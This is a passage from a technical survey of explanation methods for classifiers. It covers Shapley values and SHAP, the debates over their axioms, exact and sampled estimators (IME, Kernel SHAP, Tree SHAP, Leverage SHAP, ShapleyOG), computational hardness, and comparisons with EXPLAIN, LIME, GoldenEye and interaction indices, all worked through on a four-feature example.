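Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice of game should depend on the use. Someone who wants to know how a bank's model works should draw replacement values regardless of the known features, so that features the model ignores get no credit. A biologist who uses a model to search for important genes should draw values that fit the known features, which spreads credit among correlated genes.

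They tested both halves of this argument. On loan data, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one at a time, to their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell faster when they ranked by the first kind of value. This was guaranteed for their linear model, because that value, β_i(x_i − μ_i), is exactly the change caused by moving feature i from x_i to its mean μ_i. In the gene experiment, they simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. Ranking genes by the second kind of value identified more of the 40 at each position of the ranking, which was not guaranteed.

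The reply defends the use of Shapley values but drops the claim that the axioms select them. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want studies to report the game along with the attributions.

### Whether the axioms suit an explanation

Even when the game is settled, Kumar and colleagues object to additivity because adding two games has little meaning in itself. Without this axiom, one could divide the excess equally among all features that have any effect. In the example, A1, A2 and A3 would each get 1/4, and efficiency, symmetry and dummy would still hold. But equal division would also give 2 each to two features that contribute 1 and 3 in a linear model, and Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity is needed to prevent this. Young's theorem uses consistency instead of additivity to derive the Shapley value, so this objection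 has little force against SHAP.

Their next argument is harder to answer. If a model multiplies independent features that each have a mean of zero, its expected output stays at zero until all the features are known, so every feature gets the same Shapley value, regardless of the features' values. For the input (10, 1, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/3. Yet raising the third feature by 1 would raise the output to 11, while raising the first by 1 would raise it only to 1.1. The equal split is defensible as a division of credit, but it doesn't show which change would affect the output most.

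The sign of a Shapley value can mislead in the same way. Kumar and colleagues use a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and a Shapley value of 2. This output is the maximum, so any change in x would lower it, even though her above-average x and its positive contribution suggest that a higher x would raise it. In the example classifier, changing A2 in (1,0,0,1) would lower the output by 1, but the Shapley value of A2 is only 5/24 because the formula averages the effect of that change with other movements in the output.

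Three papers from 2023 compare Shapley values with explanations in the form of rules. In these papers, a feature is relevant if it belongs to a set of values that guarantees the prediction and from which no value can be dropped. For the input (0,0,0,0), A1 = 0 alone guarantees class 0 and there is no other such set, so A2 and A3 are irrelevant. Yet their Shapley values for class 1 are 1/24 each. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can get a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for yes/no functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that they occur because the formula averages over every coalition, including some that should not count in an explanation.

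The value of 1/24 is correct. While A1 is unknown, learning that A2 equals A3 makes class 1 more likely, and the formula includes that increase. The value misleads only a reader who takes any nonzero value to mean that the prediction depended on the feature. A relevant feature can also get a value of zero, when its upward and downward effects on the prediction cancel. This is worse, because a feature that the classifier ignores gets the same value.

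Lundberg and Lee also asked people online to divide credit themselves. In one story, a sickness score was 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. In the other, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, one dollar for each correct answer by the top scorer. Measured from a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 1 for each symptom when both are present, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. The most common answers, among 30 people for the first story and 52 for the second, agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. The second story is about sharing money, the kind of problem for which Shapley devised his formula. The answers are evidence that people find the division fair, but the study did not test whether it helps anyone understand a classifier.

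A classifier with more than two classes outputs a probability for each class. According to *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026), imposing the Shapley axioms on all outputs at once rules out any attribution that links one output to another. A method meant to show such links has to weaken an axiom, such as efficiency or additivity.

### From single predictions to summary plots

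To describe a whole model, users calculate Shapley values for many instances and show them in a SHAP summary plot. The plot has a row for each feature, and each row has a point for each instance. The point's horizontal position is the Shapley value, and its colour shows whether the feature's own value is high or low. The mean absolute Shapley value of a feature is used as its global importance.

The choice of game affects the plot as much as it affects a single explanation. Chen and colleagues made plots for a linear model trained on health survey data to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. In one plot, body mass index had no importance. In another, which used replacement values that fit the known features, body mass index got credit because it correlates with the features in the model, and the other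 features became less important. The second plot could help an auditor find a hidden stand-in for a forbidden feature, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which features the model uses.

The 16 inputs of the example classifier fall into four groups of four, with these Shapley values for class 1:

| Inputs | A1 | A2 and A3, each | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 = 1, A2 = A3 | 1/3 | 5/24 | 0 |
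| A1 = 1, A2 ≠ A3 | 1/6 | −5/24 | 0 |
| A1 = 0, A2 = A3 | −1/3 | 1/24 | 0 |
| A1 = 0, A2 ≠ A3 | −1/6 | −1/24 | 0 |

Each feature's signed values average zero, so the ranking ignores signs. The average sizes are 1/4 for A1, 1/8 for A2 and for A3, and 0 for A4. This makes A1 twice as important as A2 or A3, whereas permutation importance gave all three the same score because it removes one feature while the others stay known. Shapley values also count the coalitions in which A2 is known without A3, where A2 contributes nothing.

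An average also hides how a feature's influence is distributed. A feature that moves every prediction by 0.005 has the same global importance as one that moves 1% of the predictions by 0.5 and has no effect on the rest. The individual points in the full plot show this difference, which is lost in a bar chart of the averages.

Even the full plot does not show which features the classifier uses together. The colours make the effect of A1 clear, since all the points with A1 = 1 lie to the right of zero and all those with A1 = 0 to the left. In the row for A2, both colours appear at each of the four positions, because the sign depends on whether A2 equals A3 and not on A2 itself. A reader can see that A2 matters, but the pattern looks like noise. Plotting only the points with A2 = 0 and colouring them by A3 would separate positive from negative values, but the user must already suspect that A3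 is the partner, and with 20 features there are 190 pairs to try.

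## How Shapley values are computed

A SHAP summary plot uses Shapley values for many instances, but calculating them exactly for even one instance can take too long. The formula uses the worth of every coalition, and n features form 2ⁿ coalitions because each feature is either known or unknown. The times in the table assume one millisecond per coalition.

| Features | Coalitions | Time |
|---|---|---|
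| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 12 days |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

Computing a coalition's worth usually takes more than one call to the classifier, because the worth is an average over replacement values. Programs therefore either estimate the Shapley values from a sample or use the internal structure of a particular type of model.

### Sampling random orders

The Shapley value of feature i is its average effect over all orders of revealing the features, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate. For an instance x, IME takes these steps:

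1. Draw a random order of the features and a random input y.
2. Build an input that takes its values from x for feature i and for every feature before i in the order, and from y for the rest.
3. Build a second input that differs only in taking feature i from y as well.
4. Subtract the second output from the first.
5. Repeat this m times and average the differences.

Suppose we want the Shapley value of A2 for the instance x = (1,0,0,1), and we draw the order A3, A1, A2, A4 and y = (0,1,1,0). A3 and A1 come before A2, so they keep their values from x, while A4 takes its value from y. The two inputs differ only in A2, which comes from x in (1,0,0,0) and from y in (1,1,0,0). Their outputs are 1 and 0, so this sample is the difference, 1. Other draws can give 0 or −1, and the average approaches 5/24 as the number of draws grows.

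The estimate is unbiased, and its standard error is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of a single sample. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Since every sample lies between −1 and 1, σ is at most 1. If σ is 1, Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that about 65,000 samples per feature, or 130,000 calls, bring 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value, however many features there are. For A2 in the example, σ² is 0.33 and about 22,000 samples are enough. That is far more than the 16 calls that give the exact answer, so sampling only makes sense when there are too many coalitions to list.

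Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained eight kinds of classifier on 23 datasets. On the synthetic datasets, where they could calculate the exact values, about 1,000 samples per feature gave a reasonably low error, and with more than 10,000 all the estimates were very close. Models that had learned little needed few samples because their outputs hardly varied. On an ordinary laptop, reaching the 0.01 target took less than a minute for most pairs of dataset and classifier. The main exception was a heart arrhythmia dataset with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes model took more than an hour. The cause was probably a slow classifier, at roughly a tenth of a second per call, because the samples varied so little that the formula requires fewer than 20,000 in total.

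IME calls the classifier twice for each sample, and each sample covers only one feature. Permutation SHAP instead starts from y and switches the features to their values in x one at a time, following the random order. This gives a sample for every feature from n + 1 calls instead of 2n. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) describes permutation SHAP as the most popular of the methods that average random samples.

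### Kernel SHAP: LIME's regression with different weights

For LIME's regression to return Shapley values, Lundberg and Lee require a squared-error loss, no penalty on complexity and, for each coalition S of n features, the weight

π(S) = (n − 1) / (C(n,|S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)),

where C(n,|S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Kernel SHAP applies this regression as follows:

1. Choose a set of coalitions.
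2. For each coalition, keep the instance's values for the known features, fill in the others from background data, and average the classifier's outputs.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts these averages from which features are known, using the weights π(S).
4. Report the coefficients.

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, because the formula divides by zero. Kernel SHAP replaces these two weights with exact conditions. The model's constant must equal the average output, and the constant and coefficients must add up to the prediction. The next table compares the weights for four features with those of LIME's Python package at its default width.

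| Features removed or changed | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | infinite |

LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the instance, but Kernel SHAP's rise again as the coalition becomes nearly empty. The Kernel SHAP surrogate is therefore not a local approximation. Its coefficients are correct Shapley values even where the linear model fits badly. For the instance (1,0,0,1), a fit to all the coalitions gives exactly 1/3, 5/24, 5/24 and 0. When only A1 and A2 are known, the same surrogate predicts 0.79, but the classifier's expected output is 0.5.

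With many features, Kernel SHAP fits the model to a random sample of coalitions, chosen with probabilities proportional to their weights. Every call then contributes to all n estimates. If the game is additive, the regression recovers the exact values once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine the coefficients. Otherwise, the error depends on how far the game is from additive.

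Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with the sampling of orders and with LIME on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of 100. Kernel SHAP needed fewer calls than sampling for the same accuracy, while LIME's results could differ considerably from the Shapley values. Their version of Kernel SHAP included a lasso penalty, which favours explanations with few nonzero values. This penalty suited the second tree particularly well, so the comparison does not measure the benefit of the regression alone.

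The SHAP library improves the sampling in two ways. It pairs every sampled coalition with its complement, the set of all the other features, and avoids drawing the same coalition twice. In the experiments in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024), pairing alone reduced the error by a factor of about four or more.

### Tree SHAP: using the paths of a decision tree

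A decision tree sends each input down exactly one path to a leaf, which makes an exact calculation possible without listing coalitions. If the features are independent, it goes as follows:

1. List the tests on the path to each leaf.
2. Express the probability of reaching the leaf, given a coalition, as a product with one factor per feature. The factor of a known feature is 1 if the instance passes the test and 0 if it fails. The factor of an unknown feature is the share of the data that passes.
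3. Multiply this probability by the leaf's output and calculate the Shapley values of the resulting game.
4. Add up the values over all leaves. For a forest, average them over the trees.

Step 3 is fast because the game is a product. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) explains that writing the Shapley weights as an integral reduces each value to the integral of a polynomial in one variable. A computer can calculate this integral exactly from the polynomial's values at a few points.

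The tree for the example classifier, which tests A1, then A2, then A3, has two leaves with output 1. For the instance (1,0,0,1), they contribute the following:

| Leaf | A1 | A2 | A3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 = 1, A2 = 0, A3 = 0 | 7/24 | 7/24 | 7/24 | 7/8 |
| A1 = 1, A2 = 1, A3 = 1 | 1/24 | −1/12 | −1/12 | −1/8 |
| Both | 1/3 | 5/24 | 5/24 | 3/4 |

The instance reaches the first leaf, so revealing its features raises the probability of that leaf from 1/8 to 1, and the three features share the increase equally. The probability of the second leaf falls from 1/8 to 0. A1 still gets a small positive value there, because learning that A1 = 1 makes the leaf more likely while A2 and A3 are unknown. Each feature's total over the leaves equals its Shapley value from the full formula.

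The amount of computation in Tree SHAP depends on the number of leaves and the length of the paths. A tree of depth ten has at most 1,024 leaves, with at most ten features on each path, even if the dataset has 1,000 features. But Tree SHAP needs access to the tree's tests and leaf values, so it does not treat the model as a black box. It can be used by a bank on its own random forest, but not by an outsider who can only query a secret scoring model.

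### How hard exact computation is

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) examines which other models allow a fast exact calculation. It proves that, when the features are independent, computing a model's SHAP values is as hard as computing its average output, apart from a polynomial amount of extra work. One direction of the proof is simple. The SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average.

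The other direction, computing Shapley values from average outputs, takes more steps. Van den Broeck and colleagues raise every feature's probability of having the instance's value by an amount that depends on a number z, then compute the average output again. Multiplied by (1+z)ⁿ, this average is a polynomial in z, and the coefficient of zᵏ is the sum of the expected outputs of all coalitions of size k. Repeating the calculation for n + 1 different values of z gives enough equations to solve for these sums, which are then used to compute the Shapley values.

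The theorem implies that SHAP values are fast to compute for linear regression, decision trees and random forests, because a program can compute these models' average outputs in polynomial time. For logistic regression, naive Bayes classifiers and neural networks with sigmoid units, computing SHAP values is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

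Logistic regression belongs to the second group, even though it is one of the simplest models in use, because Shapley values for its probability are hard to compute. Its log-odds are a linear function of the features, so their Shapley values take only one multiplication per feature. A user who can accept an explanation of the log-odds avoids the problem.

Computing SHAP values becomes hard even for trivial models if the features depend on each other and replacement values must fit the known features. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that returns the value of one feature. When the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, it is NP-hard to decide whether a SHAP value of this model exceeds a given threshold. When the distribution is a table of data, computing the SHAP values is #P-hard, although computing the model's average output takes only one pass through the table.

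This result also affects Tree SHAP. In 2020 Lundberg and colleagues described a polynomial-time version meant to account for dependence between features. Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example in which it returns wrong values, and show that the problem it tries to solve is #P-hard. So no correction can make it both exact and fast in general, unless many other problems that researchers consider intractable have fast solutions. The calculation for independent features is unaffected.

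Hardness results describe the worst case, and individual models can be easier. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes exact values for neural networks on datasets where this was previously infeasible, using the dataset mean as the only background point. Musco and Witter note that even for estimates, guaranteeing a small relative error for every possible game is NP-hard, so a guarantee for a fast estimator has to depend on the game.

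### Newer estimators

Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP keeps Kernel SHAP's regression but changes which coalitions it samples. With 100 features, Kernel SHAP draws coalitions of size 1 about 25 times as often as coalitions of size 50, whereas Leverage SHAP draws every size equally often. The name comes from the leverage score, which measures how much a data point can influence a regression. Here each data point is a coalition, and its score depends only on its size.

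For a fixed accuracy, Leverage SHAP needs a number of calls proportional to n log n. The guaranteed error is larger for games that are further from additive. Kernel SHAP had no comparable guarantee when Musco and Witter introduced Leverage SHAP, but they report that Tyler Chen and colleagues proved one in 2025. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) also derives error bounds for both methods.

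Musco and Witter tested the estimators on boosted trees, using Tree SHAP to compute the true values. The table gives the mean error on four of their eight datasets with ten calls per feature. The error is the squared distance between the estimated and true values, divided by the squared size of the true values.

| Dataset | Basic Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
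| California | 0.0300 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Adult | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

An error of 0.0139 means the estimates are off by about 12% of the overall size of the Shapley values. Leverage SHAP halved the error of the library's version on average across the datasets. The two improvements already in the library made a larger difference than Leverage SHAP did on most of these datasets, so a user of the current library has less to gain from Leverage SHAP than a comparison with basic Kernel SHAP suggests.

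Later estimators replace the linear surrogate with a more flexible one. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds products of features to the regression. Regression MSR, the method of Witter and colleagues, fits a function such as boosted trees to the sampled coalitions. The method then computes that function's Shapley values exactly, estimates those of the remaining error by sampling, and adds the two, which is valid because Shapley values are additive. Its error was up to 11 times lower than Permutation SHAP's, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With few model calls, though, the tree version did worse than Kernel SHAP because there was too little data to fit the trees well.

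The advantage also depends on the model being explained. When *Verified SHAP* compared estimators on neural networks, Leverage SHAP again did better than Kernel SHAP, but the tree version of Regression MSR did well on some datasets and badly on others. A tree surrogate can closely approximate a tree model, so earlier tests on tree models probably favoured it.

Pairing each coalition with its complement works well because Shapley values depend only on the difference in worth between the two. In (1 OR 1), the expected result is 1/4 higher with both values known than with neither, and knowing one value is worth as much as knowing the other, so each value gets 1/8. OddSHAP, another improvement, fits its surrogate only to these differences, which leaves out the part of the game that doesn't affect the Shapley values.

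All of these methods choose coalitions without using the outputs of earlier calls. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead uses a statistical model of the game to pick the coalition expected to be most informative about the Shapley values. It needs fewer calls, but choosing the coalitions takes so much computation that a run of 2,048 calls could last up to 23 hours. ShapleyOG uses the differences between complements and refits its statistical model less often. On a crime dataset with 101 features, this cut the extra computation for 2,048 calls from 18 hours to less than a minute, with similar accuracy.

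Rundel and colleagues tested ShapleyOG on 15 kinds of prediction with 13 to 111 features, using between 256 and 8,192 calls to the model. It had the lowest average error at every number of calls, and it sometimes needed only about half as many calls as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. ShapleyOG reaches a given accuracy sooner than OddSHAP if each call takes 0.1 seconds or more, but later if a call takes 0.01 seconds. Other methods did better than ShapleyOG on some predictions with at most 20 features.

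### Background data

These error figures measure the distance from the Shapley values of a fixed game. If the game averages over background data, the choice of those data adds an error that none of the figures include. Sarpong and Commey point out that Kernel SHAP, by default, fills in missing features from a fixed reference set, regardless of the known features. With K background rows, each coalition requires K calls to the classifier, so 2,048 coalitions and 100 rows require 204,800 calls.

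A smaller background is faster but less reliable. Suppose a user explains (1,0,0,1) with K rows drawn at random from the 16 possible inputs and computes the Shapley values for that background exactly. The true value for A2 is 0.208. The standard error is 0.11 with ten rows, about half of the true value, and 0.03 with 100 rows. Sampling more coalitions does not reduce this error, because all of them use the same rows. IME draws a new input y for every sample, so taking more samples reduces the error from both the coalitions and the background.

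The background that needs the least computation is a single row containing the mean of each feature. Lundberg and Lee derive it as an approximation that holds if the features are independent and the model is linear. For other models it can be badly wrong. For example, suppose f(x) = x² and x is −1 or 1 equally often. The output is always 1, so the Shapley value of x is 0 for every instance. The mean of x is 0, an input that never occurs, and f(0) = 0. With the mean as the background, x therefore gets a value of 1 − 0 = 1.

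### Text classifiers and language models

Evaluating a coalition of text features usually takes only one call to the classifier, because a program can delete the words or passages left out of the coalition. With a large language model, that call may take a second or more. A 200-word review has about 10⁶⁰ coalitions of words, but a text split into ten passages has only 1,024, which take about 17 minutes at one second per call. Using passages as features can therefore make an exact calculation practical, although a passage's value does not show which of its words mattered.

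ShapleyOG's tests include a language model applied to IMDB film reviews, with 14 features per explanation and so 16,384 coalitions. Rundel and colleagues ranked seven estimators by their error in 30 runs. With 256 calls, ShapleyOG's average rank was 2.9 on the reviews and 1.4 over all the games. Its rank on the reviews improved to 2.0 with 2,048 calls and 1.7 with 8,192.

At one second per call, 256 calls take about four minutes, 8,192 take 2.3 hours, and the exact calculation takes 4.6 hours. ShapleyOG was thus least dominant on these reviews at the small budgets that slow models require, and it needed half of all the coalitions to reach its best rank. The ranks do not show how large the errors were. For short texts like these, a user who has time for thousands of calls may be better off computing the exact values.

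## The four methods side by side

SHAP's results for the example classifier differ from those of EXPLAIN and LIME even when the Shapley values are computed exactly. The table shows the results for both instances, each for the class the classifier assigned to it. EXPLAIN's scores are probability differences. LIME's results are shown for its default kernel width and for a small one.

| Instance and method | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
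|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0,1), EXPLAIN | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (1,0,0,1), LIME, width 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| (1,0,0,1), LIME, width 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| (1,0,0,1), SHAP | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| (0,0,1,0), EXPLAIN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0,1,0), LIME, width 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| (0,0,1,0), LIME, width 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| (0,0,1,0), SHAP | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
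| Whole dataset, GoldenEye | alone | with A3 | with A2 | irrelevant |

All the methods treat A4 as irrelevant, but they disagree about A1. For (1,0,0,1), A1 matters as much as A2 according to EXPLAIN, 1.6 times as much according to SHAP and about eight times as much according to LIME at its default width. EXPLAIN changes one value while the other three stay fixed, so any of the three relevant features can overturn the prediction. LIME's default samples change about half of the features, and once A3 may have changed, knowing A2 helps very little. SHAP averages over both situations and those in between.

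For (0,0,1,0), LIME and SHAP detect both reasons for class 0 because they also change several values at once, which EXPLAIN never does.

GoldenEye's result is the same for both instances because it describes the whole dataset. It is also the only result that links A2 with A3. Their equal scores in the other rows don't establish a link, because a classifier that added A2 and A3 together would also give them equal scores.

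### What each method needs

The next table compares the methods' requirements. The last row assumes 20 features, ten intervals per feature for EXPLAIN, the default number of samples for LIME, 2,048 coalitions and 100 background rows for Kernel SHAP, and 1,000 rows of data for GoldenEye.

| | GoldenEye | EXPLAIN | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which features does the classifier use together? | How far does the prediction move if one value is hidden? | Which simple model imitates the classifier around this instance? | How much does each value contribute to the gap between this prediction and the average? |
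| Scope | Dataset | One instance | One instance | One instance |
| Form of the output | Groups of features | A score per feature | Coefficients of a surrogate | Shares that add up to the gap |
| Classifier's output | Labels | Probabilities | Probabilities | Probabilities or log-odds |
| Data | Complete rows | How often each value of a feature occurs | A summary of each column | Background rows |
| Calls to the classifier | About 210,000 | 201 | 5,000 | 204,800 |

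GoldenEye's figure is an estimate for one full pass of the search that Henelius and colleagues describe, with one shuffle per grouping. The pass tries 20 releases, then 19, and so on down to two. Including the baseline, this makes 210 groupings, each requiring new predictions for all 1,000 rows.

GoldenEye makes far more calls than EXPLAIN needs for one instance, but those calls cover the whole dataset. Explaining all 1,000 instances takes 201,000 calls with EXPLAIN, five million with LIME and about 205 million with Kernel SHAP. GoldenEye therefore needs about as many calls as EXPLAIN to explain the whole dataset, and far fewer than LIME or Kernel SHAP.

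The choice of method can also depend on what data each one needs. EXPLAIN and LIME need only a summary of each column, while GoldenEye and Kernel SHAP need actual rows. A hospital could therefore use EXPLAIN or LIME without giving the analyst any patient records.

### How the three kinds of score are related

The numbers from EXPLAIN, LIME and SHAP look unrelated, but for the example classifier they all come from the same set of differences. As in the formula that Štrumbelj and Kononenko used, let Δ(S) be the change in the expected output when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S) over all coalitions S of the other features. The largest of these coalitions contains every other feature, and its term is

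(1/n) · (Δ(N) − Δ(N \ {i})).

The difference in brackets is EXPLAIN's probability difference if both methods average over replacement values the same way. For A2 in (1,0,0,1), it is 1/2, so this term contributes 1/8 to the Shapley value of 5/24. The remaining 1/12 comes from coalitions in which other values are also unknown. For (0,0,1,0), the term is zero for every feature, and the Shapley values come entirely from the smaller coalitions.

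The sum begins with the empty coalition, whose difference is Δ({i}), the effect of learning feature i when nothing else is known. For (1,0,0,1), this difference is 1/4 for A1 and zero for A2 and A3.

LIME's width determines where between these two ends its coefficients lie. In the example, a weighted sample keeps each feature's value with probability q. This is equivalent to knowing the feature with probability p = 2q − 1 and otherwise drawing its value at random. In a fit without a penalty, LIME's coefficient is therefore

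β_i = 2 · Σ p^|S| · (1 − p)^(n−1−|S|) · (Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S)),

where the sum runs over the same coalitions as before. The factor of two arises because LIME compares a feature's own value with the opposite value, while the other methods compare it with the average of the two.

- As the neighbourhood grows, p approaches 0 and only the empty coalition counts. The coefficients approach 2Δ({i}), or 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 for (1,0,0,1).
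- As the neighbourhood shrinks, p approaches 1 and only the largest coalition counts. The coefficients approach twice EXPLAIN's differences, which is 1, 1, 1 and 0 for (1,0,0,1) and zero throughout for (0,0,1,0).

At LIME's default width, p is only 0.11, so the default explanation comes close to measuring each feature on its own. This is why A2 and A3 almost disappear from it.

The same formula also gives SHAP's Shapley values, each of which equals half of LIME's coefficient averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1. For A2 in (1,0,0,1), half of the coefficient is p(1 + p)/4, and its average is 5/24. In this example, SHAP combines LIME's explanations for every size of neighbourhood, so the user does not have to choose a width.

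The factor is two only because both values of each feature are equally common. In a small neighbourhood it is 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of the data with the instance's value for that feature. Unlike EXPLAIN's scores, LIME's coefficients in a small neighbourhood are therefore not lower for common values. If A1 were 1 in 90% of the data, its coefficient for (1,0,0,1) would still approach 1 as the neighbourhood shrinks.

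Covert and colleagues derive related links by still removing features by averaging and changing only the weights in LIME's regression. If the regression includes only the full coalition and those that lack one feature, each coefficient is the difference made by removing that feature alone, as in EXPLAIN. If all coalitions have equal weight, the coefficients are Banzhaf values, another way of dividing credit that comes from the study of voting power. A feature's Banzhaf value is the plain average of its contributions to all coalitions. For (1,0,0,1), the values are 5/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 0, which add up to 11/16, not the full gap of 3/4. Each value is half the corresponding LIME coefficient at p = 1/2.

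### Three choices behind every method

Covert and colleagues describe each explanation method by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it observes, and how it summarises the result. The options for each choice can be combined freely, and they did this to create and compare more than 60 new methods. Their list of 26 existing methods includes LIME, SHAP and permutation importance but neither EXPLAIN nor GoldenEye. The places of these two methods in the next table are inferred from their definitions.

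| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPLAIN | Averages over the feature's values | One prediction | Removes one feature at a time |
| Permutation importance | Shuffles the feature's values | Error over the dataset | Removes one feature at a time |
| LIME for tables | Draws a different value | One prediction | Fits a linear model |
| SHAP | Averages over background data, or over values that fit the known features | One prediction | Shapley values |
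| GoldenEye | Shuffles groups separately within each class | Share of unchanged labels over the dataset | Searches for groups |

Some of the methods in the table are very similar. EXPLAIN and permutation importance both replace one feature at a time with values drawn without regard to the other features, and differ mainly in what they measure. If SHAP draws values that fit the known features, it and prediction difference analysis, the version of EXPLAIN for images, differ only in how they summarize the results.

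Covert and colleagues argue that LIME for tables does not fully remove a feature. They require that the function describing removal not depend on the removed value, but LIME always replaces that value with a different one. With yes/no features, the replacement reveals the original. When LIME removes A2 = 0 from (1,0,0,1), the new value is always 1, so the classifier still receives information about A2. Always choosing a different value also produces the factor of two.

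GoldenEye fits the framework poorly. In the framework, the quantity under study depends on which features remain known, whereas GoldenEye's fidelity depends on how the features are grouped, and every feature still has a value. GoldenEye breaks the relations between features without withholding any of them, so a feature shuffled alone within its class still carries its own information about the class.

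Some parts of GoldenEye have counterparts among the 26 methods. Like GoldenEye, Shapley Effects compares a model's outputs under partial information with its full outputs over a dataset. The Masking Model method divides the features of an image into an influential set and the rest. GoldenEye's pruning step is ordinary removal if it shuffles over the whole dataset.

### Shapley interaction indices

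The closest counterpart to GoldenEye's groups within the Shapley approach is an interaction index, which gives scores to sets of features as well as to single ones. The Shapley interaction index for a pair of features i and j is a weighted average of

Δ(T ∪ {i, j}) − Δ(T ∪ {i}) − Δ(T ∪ {j}) + Δ(T)

over all coalitions T of the other features. This is what the two features add together beyond what each adds alone. As Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, explain, a positive difference means synergy and a negative one redundancy, while zero means that the two contributions simply add up. When T is empty, the expression is the interaction term that Štrumbelj and Kononenko used to derive their contributions.

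For (1,0,0,1), the index is 3/8 for A2 with A3, 1/8 for A1 with either of them, and zero for any pair that includes A4. For (0,0,1,0) and class 0, it is 1/8 for A2 with A3 and −1/8 for A1 with either of them. The latter is negative because there are two sufficient reasons for class 0, and knowing one makes the other redundant. The mean absolute values over all 16 inputs are 1/4 for A2 with A3 and 1/8 for A1 with either A2 or A3. This agrees with GoldenEye, which groups A2 with A3 and adds A1 only at a stricter threshold.

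Pair scores and Shapley values together do not generally add up to the prediction's distance from the average, because the Shapley values already contain a share of each interaction. Several indices correct this by recalculating the single scores. The k-SII index keeps the pair scores above, while the Shapley Taylor index changes them too. For (1,0,0,1), with scores for single features and pairs only, they give the following results:

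| Index | A1 | A2 and A3, each | A2 with A3 | A1 with A2 and A1 with A3, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 5/24 | −1/24 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Shapley Taylor | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/12 |

Both rows add up to 3/4. They differ because the classifier also has a three-way effect, which each index must split among smaller sets in its own way. The −1/24 for A2 is a by-product of this split, not evidence that A2 = 0 opposes class 1. If the user also allows sets of three, the indices agree, and each gives 1/4 to A1, 1/4 to the pair and 1/4 to the trio.

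Calculating interactions exactly takes no more calls to the classifier than calculating Shapley values exactly, since both use the worth of every coalition. When there are too many features to evaluate every coalition, a program has to estimate the interactions. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) introduced a sampling estimator for interactions of any size that has no systematic error and approaches the true scores as the number of samples grows. PolySHAP uses products of features only to improve estimates of ordinary Shapley values.

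The SHAP library computes interactions only between pairs of features, and only for tree-based models. The Python package shapiq has seven interaction estimators that work with any model and a faster method for trees, and it can draw the results as a network of features. Muschalik and colleagues compared the estimators on 100 combinations of application, dataset and model. Different estimators did best in different areas, so users have no single default.

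The main difficulty is the number of scores, since twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 trios. *SHAP-IQ* concludes that the scores need further processing before people can make sense of them.

### Groups compared with pairwise scores

A grouping summarizes these scores in a single statement about the classifier, and it can show large groups that pairwise scores obscure. For example, if a classifier outputs the parity of five yes/no features, any four of them carry no information about the output without the fifth. Any GoldenEye threshold between 0.5 and 1 puts all five into one group. For an instance in class 1, the pairwise index gives each of the ten pairs a score of 1/8, and a reader cannot tell from these scores whether they come from one joint effect or many separate ones.

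GoldenEye also measures how well its groups describe the classifier as a whole. In the example, an average of 92% of the predictions stay the same when only A2 and A3 are grouped together. A user could form groups from pairwise scores by linking every pair above a cut-off, but the scores would not measure how much of the classifier's behaviour those groups preserve.

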